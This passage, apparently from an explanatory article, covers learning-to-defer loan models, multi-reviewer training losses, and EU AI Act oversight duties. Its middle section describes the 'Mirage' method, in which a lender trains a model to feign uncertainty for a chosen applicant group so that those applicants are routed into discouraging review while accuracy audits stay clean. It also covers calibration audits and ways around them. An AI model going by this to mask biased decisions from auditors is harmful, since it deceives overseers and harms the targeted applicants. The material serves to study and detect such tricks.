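Here r is 1 if the reviewer was right about the case and 0 otherwise. If the reviewer is right with probability e, the loss is lowest when the model outputs each class's true probability divided by 1 + e, and outputs e / (1 + e) for "defer". So "defer" gets the highest output exactly when e is larger than the probability of the most likely class. The table assumes that the loan model's probabilities are true and that the officer judges 70 percent of each kind of applicant correctly.

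| Applicant | Repay | Default | Defer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (1, 0) | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.41 | Model decides |
| Borderline (0.5, 1) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.41 | Officer decides |
| Novel (8, 2) | 0.59 | 0.001 | 0.41 | Model decides |

The novel applicant is again approved automatically, because the training cases include nobody similar. Selective labels also prevent the lender from telling whether an officer was right to refuse someone.

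The loss also works badly with many reviewers, because each reviewer who was right adds another term to it. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) simulated 24 reviewers, each right on at least 75 percent of the cases the system should refer. Each of those cases counted about 20 times as much in training as a case the classifier should decide. The paper's alternative separates the classifier's training from the estimates of the reviewers' accuracy, and it stayed close to the best possible rule as the number of reviewers grew.

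### Uncertainty as a pretext for refusing people

A lender that doesn't want certain customers could label them "uncertain" and send them into a review so slow or demanding that they give up. A regulator would then find few outright refusals to question. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a lender can build this labeling into the model.

The Mirage method trains a network normally except on a chosen group. For that group, it pushes the probabilities close together but keeps the right class slightly ahead. On one set of loans, the chosen group was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted to borrow for home improvements. The training target gave the right class a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. The model still classified about 94 percent of these people correctly, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 92 percent, so an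 audit of accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

A calibration audit can detect the trick, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. The group was only 2 percent of the data, so overall calibration error rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, but the error was 11 points in the confidence range that the attack targeted. The proposed audit therefore checks every range separately. An auditor supplies labelled cases, and the lender produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The proof shows that the model's calibration error on those cases is within the permitted limit, without revealing the model to the auditor. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, or about 70 minutes for 10,000 cases. For a large image model it took 333 seconds per case, so 10,000 cases would take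 more than five weeks.

The audit works only if the auditor's cases include enough people from the targeted group. If the lender has always turned such people away, there may be no labelled cases for them. A failed audit also doesn't prove bad intent, since a model built in good faith can be badly calibrated.

A lender could also create real uncertainty by not collecting the information that would distinguish good risks from bad ones in the group it wants to avoid. Its model would then have low but correctly calibrated confidence in its predictions for these people, so it would pass the audit. The audit also doesn't examine what happens to people after the referral.

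### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no numerical minimum, and the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

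*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the provider's technical documentation must also give the system's accuracy for specific groups of people. That could reveal a difference like the one between employed and self-employed applicants, if the documentation reports errors among the decided cases and not just overall accuracy. The paper also notes that enforcement is difficult when people dispute what the right decision was, because it is then hard to establish whether automation bias led an overseer to a wrong one. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that simply adding a human doesn't ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be a way to avoid accountability.

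These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, the trade association Leaseurope reports. The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help lenders measure errors and referral rates by group.
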